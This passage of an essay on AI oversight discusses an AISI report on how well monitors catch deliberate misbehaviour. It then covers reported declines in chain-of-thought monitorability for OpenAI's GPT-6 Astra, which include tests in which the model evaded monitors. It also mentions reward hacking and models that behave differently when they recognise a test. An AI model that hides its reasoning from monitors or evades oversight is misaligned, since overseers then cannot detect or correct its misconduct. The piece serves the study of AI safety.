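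Their picture of the present was fairly good. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, states that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. Taylor's personal view was that overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, either from its reasoning or because it admits to it. The report covers several kinds of evidence, and some of them closely resemble the choices that Christiano and jessicat faced:

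- Monitoring actions alone means that the overseer sees only y. It provides a minimum level of oversight where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but Taylor and colleagues consider it insufficient on its own.
- Written reasoning is currently the most informative source. It helps overseers notice reward hacking and models that behave differently because they recognize a test.
- Methods that read a model's internal state, such as the probes Google uses, are a promising fallback but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.
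- Training for honesty, including training a model to confess, is at an early stage. Experts disagree about whether honesty learned in training will carry over to real use.

Written reasoning is informative partly because a model needs it. A person can add 7 and 5 without writing anything but will probably want paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Similarly, if a model can't solve a hard problem without working through it in text, it will have difficulty planning something complicated without leaving a trace. This protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing, so AISI wants developers to keep measuring that ability. It would weaken much further if developers switched to designs that reason in an internal state no person can read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs would become dominant.

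Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training and use them as independent checks. This follows from the experience with penalized reasoning, since a model whose written thoughts have never been scored has been under less training pressure to censor them. Developers should also choose a source that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones they train on. Taylor and colleagues also ask developers to state which properties their safety claims depend on, because otherwise an argument that was sound for one model might fail for the next without anyone noticing.

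The report addresses a more modest question than Christiano's. Taylor notes that oversight as the report defines it is weaker than scalable oversight, which concerns whether people can supervise systems well enough to train superhuman ones. The report's estimates of likelihood and severity also apply only to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. Evidence that an overseer can catch most deliberate misconduct by today's models therefore does not show that it could safely provide the training signal for a much more capable one.

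### GPT-6 Astra

Less than four months after the AISI report, OpenAI's system card for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means the extent to which the model's written reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. According to the card, as quoted in the critical commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measured this both when testers left the model alone and when they gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

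According to the passage The Stack quotes, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the decline doesn't seem to come simply from Astra writing less. The decline appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, so the company wasn't relying only on cases where it had told the model to hide something.

*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence came largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to do so. OpenAI had seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, apparently unrelated text, and took this to indicate that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

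A lower rate of violations doesn't necessarily make up for a less effective monitor. Suppose an older model misbehaves on 100 tasks in a million and its monitor misses a tenth of those cases, or 10. If a newer model misbehaves on only 50 in a million but its monitor misses two fifths of them, 20 go unnoticed. These figures are invented, and Astra's real ones might be much better. But an overseer correcting a model through training depends on the cases it notices, and it can learn less about the rest even when the model's visible behaviour has improved.

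The reason for the decline is less clear. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a report by the technology publication The Information that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which the model passes information repeatedly through some of its layers. With this design, part of the model's reasoning takes place without natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the design. If the report is right, OpenAI has already moved some way towards the kind of design whose future AISI's experts were debating in May.

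Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that Pachocki had co-authored a 2025 paper that called the monitoring of written reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI said it would deploy Astra with more of this monitoring. That will help if the written reasoning still contains the relevant facts and nobody was reading enough of it, but it can't recover a fact the model never wrote down. The critical commentary predicts that within a year written reasoning will very probably no longer work for the purpose companies now use it for. That is one writer's forecast, but the drop from one OpenAI model to the next makes it hard to dismiss.

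The change in Astra matters more for informed oversight than a comparable change in its test scores would. Universality requires an overseer to know everything the model knows, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning has only ever had access to what the model wrote. OpenAI's measurements suggest that this written reasoning now includes less of what an overseer most needs.

### Where jailbreaks come in

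Jailbreaks have little bearing on the central worry. When a pupil gets the maths tutor to reveal a final answer, the school can usually see from the reply that the tutor broke the rule. If the same conversation had come up in training, the judges would have known enough to mark it down. But a model that nobody could jailbreak might still regularly produce plagiarized stories and get high marks from judges who didn't recognize the plagiarism.

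In his 2016 post, Christiano expected that a solution to informed oversight would also help with malicious inputs, and jailbreaks do bear on this secondary hope. An agent's answer can itself be a malicious input if it sways the overseer. Jailbreaks are a reason to doubt that today's models could resist such answers when acting as overseers, but they provide no evidence about whether an overseer that can't be swayed would know enough to give the right score.
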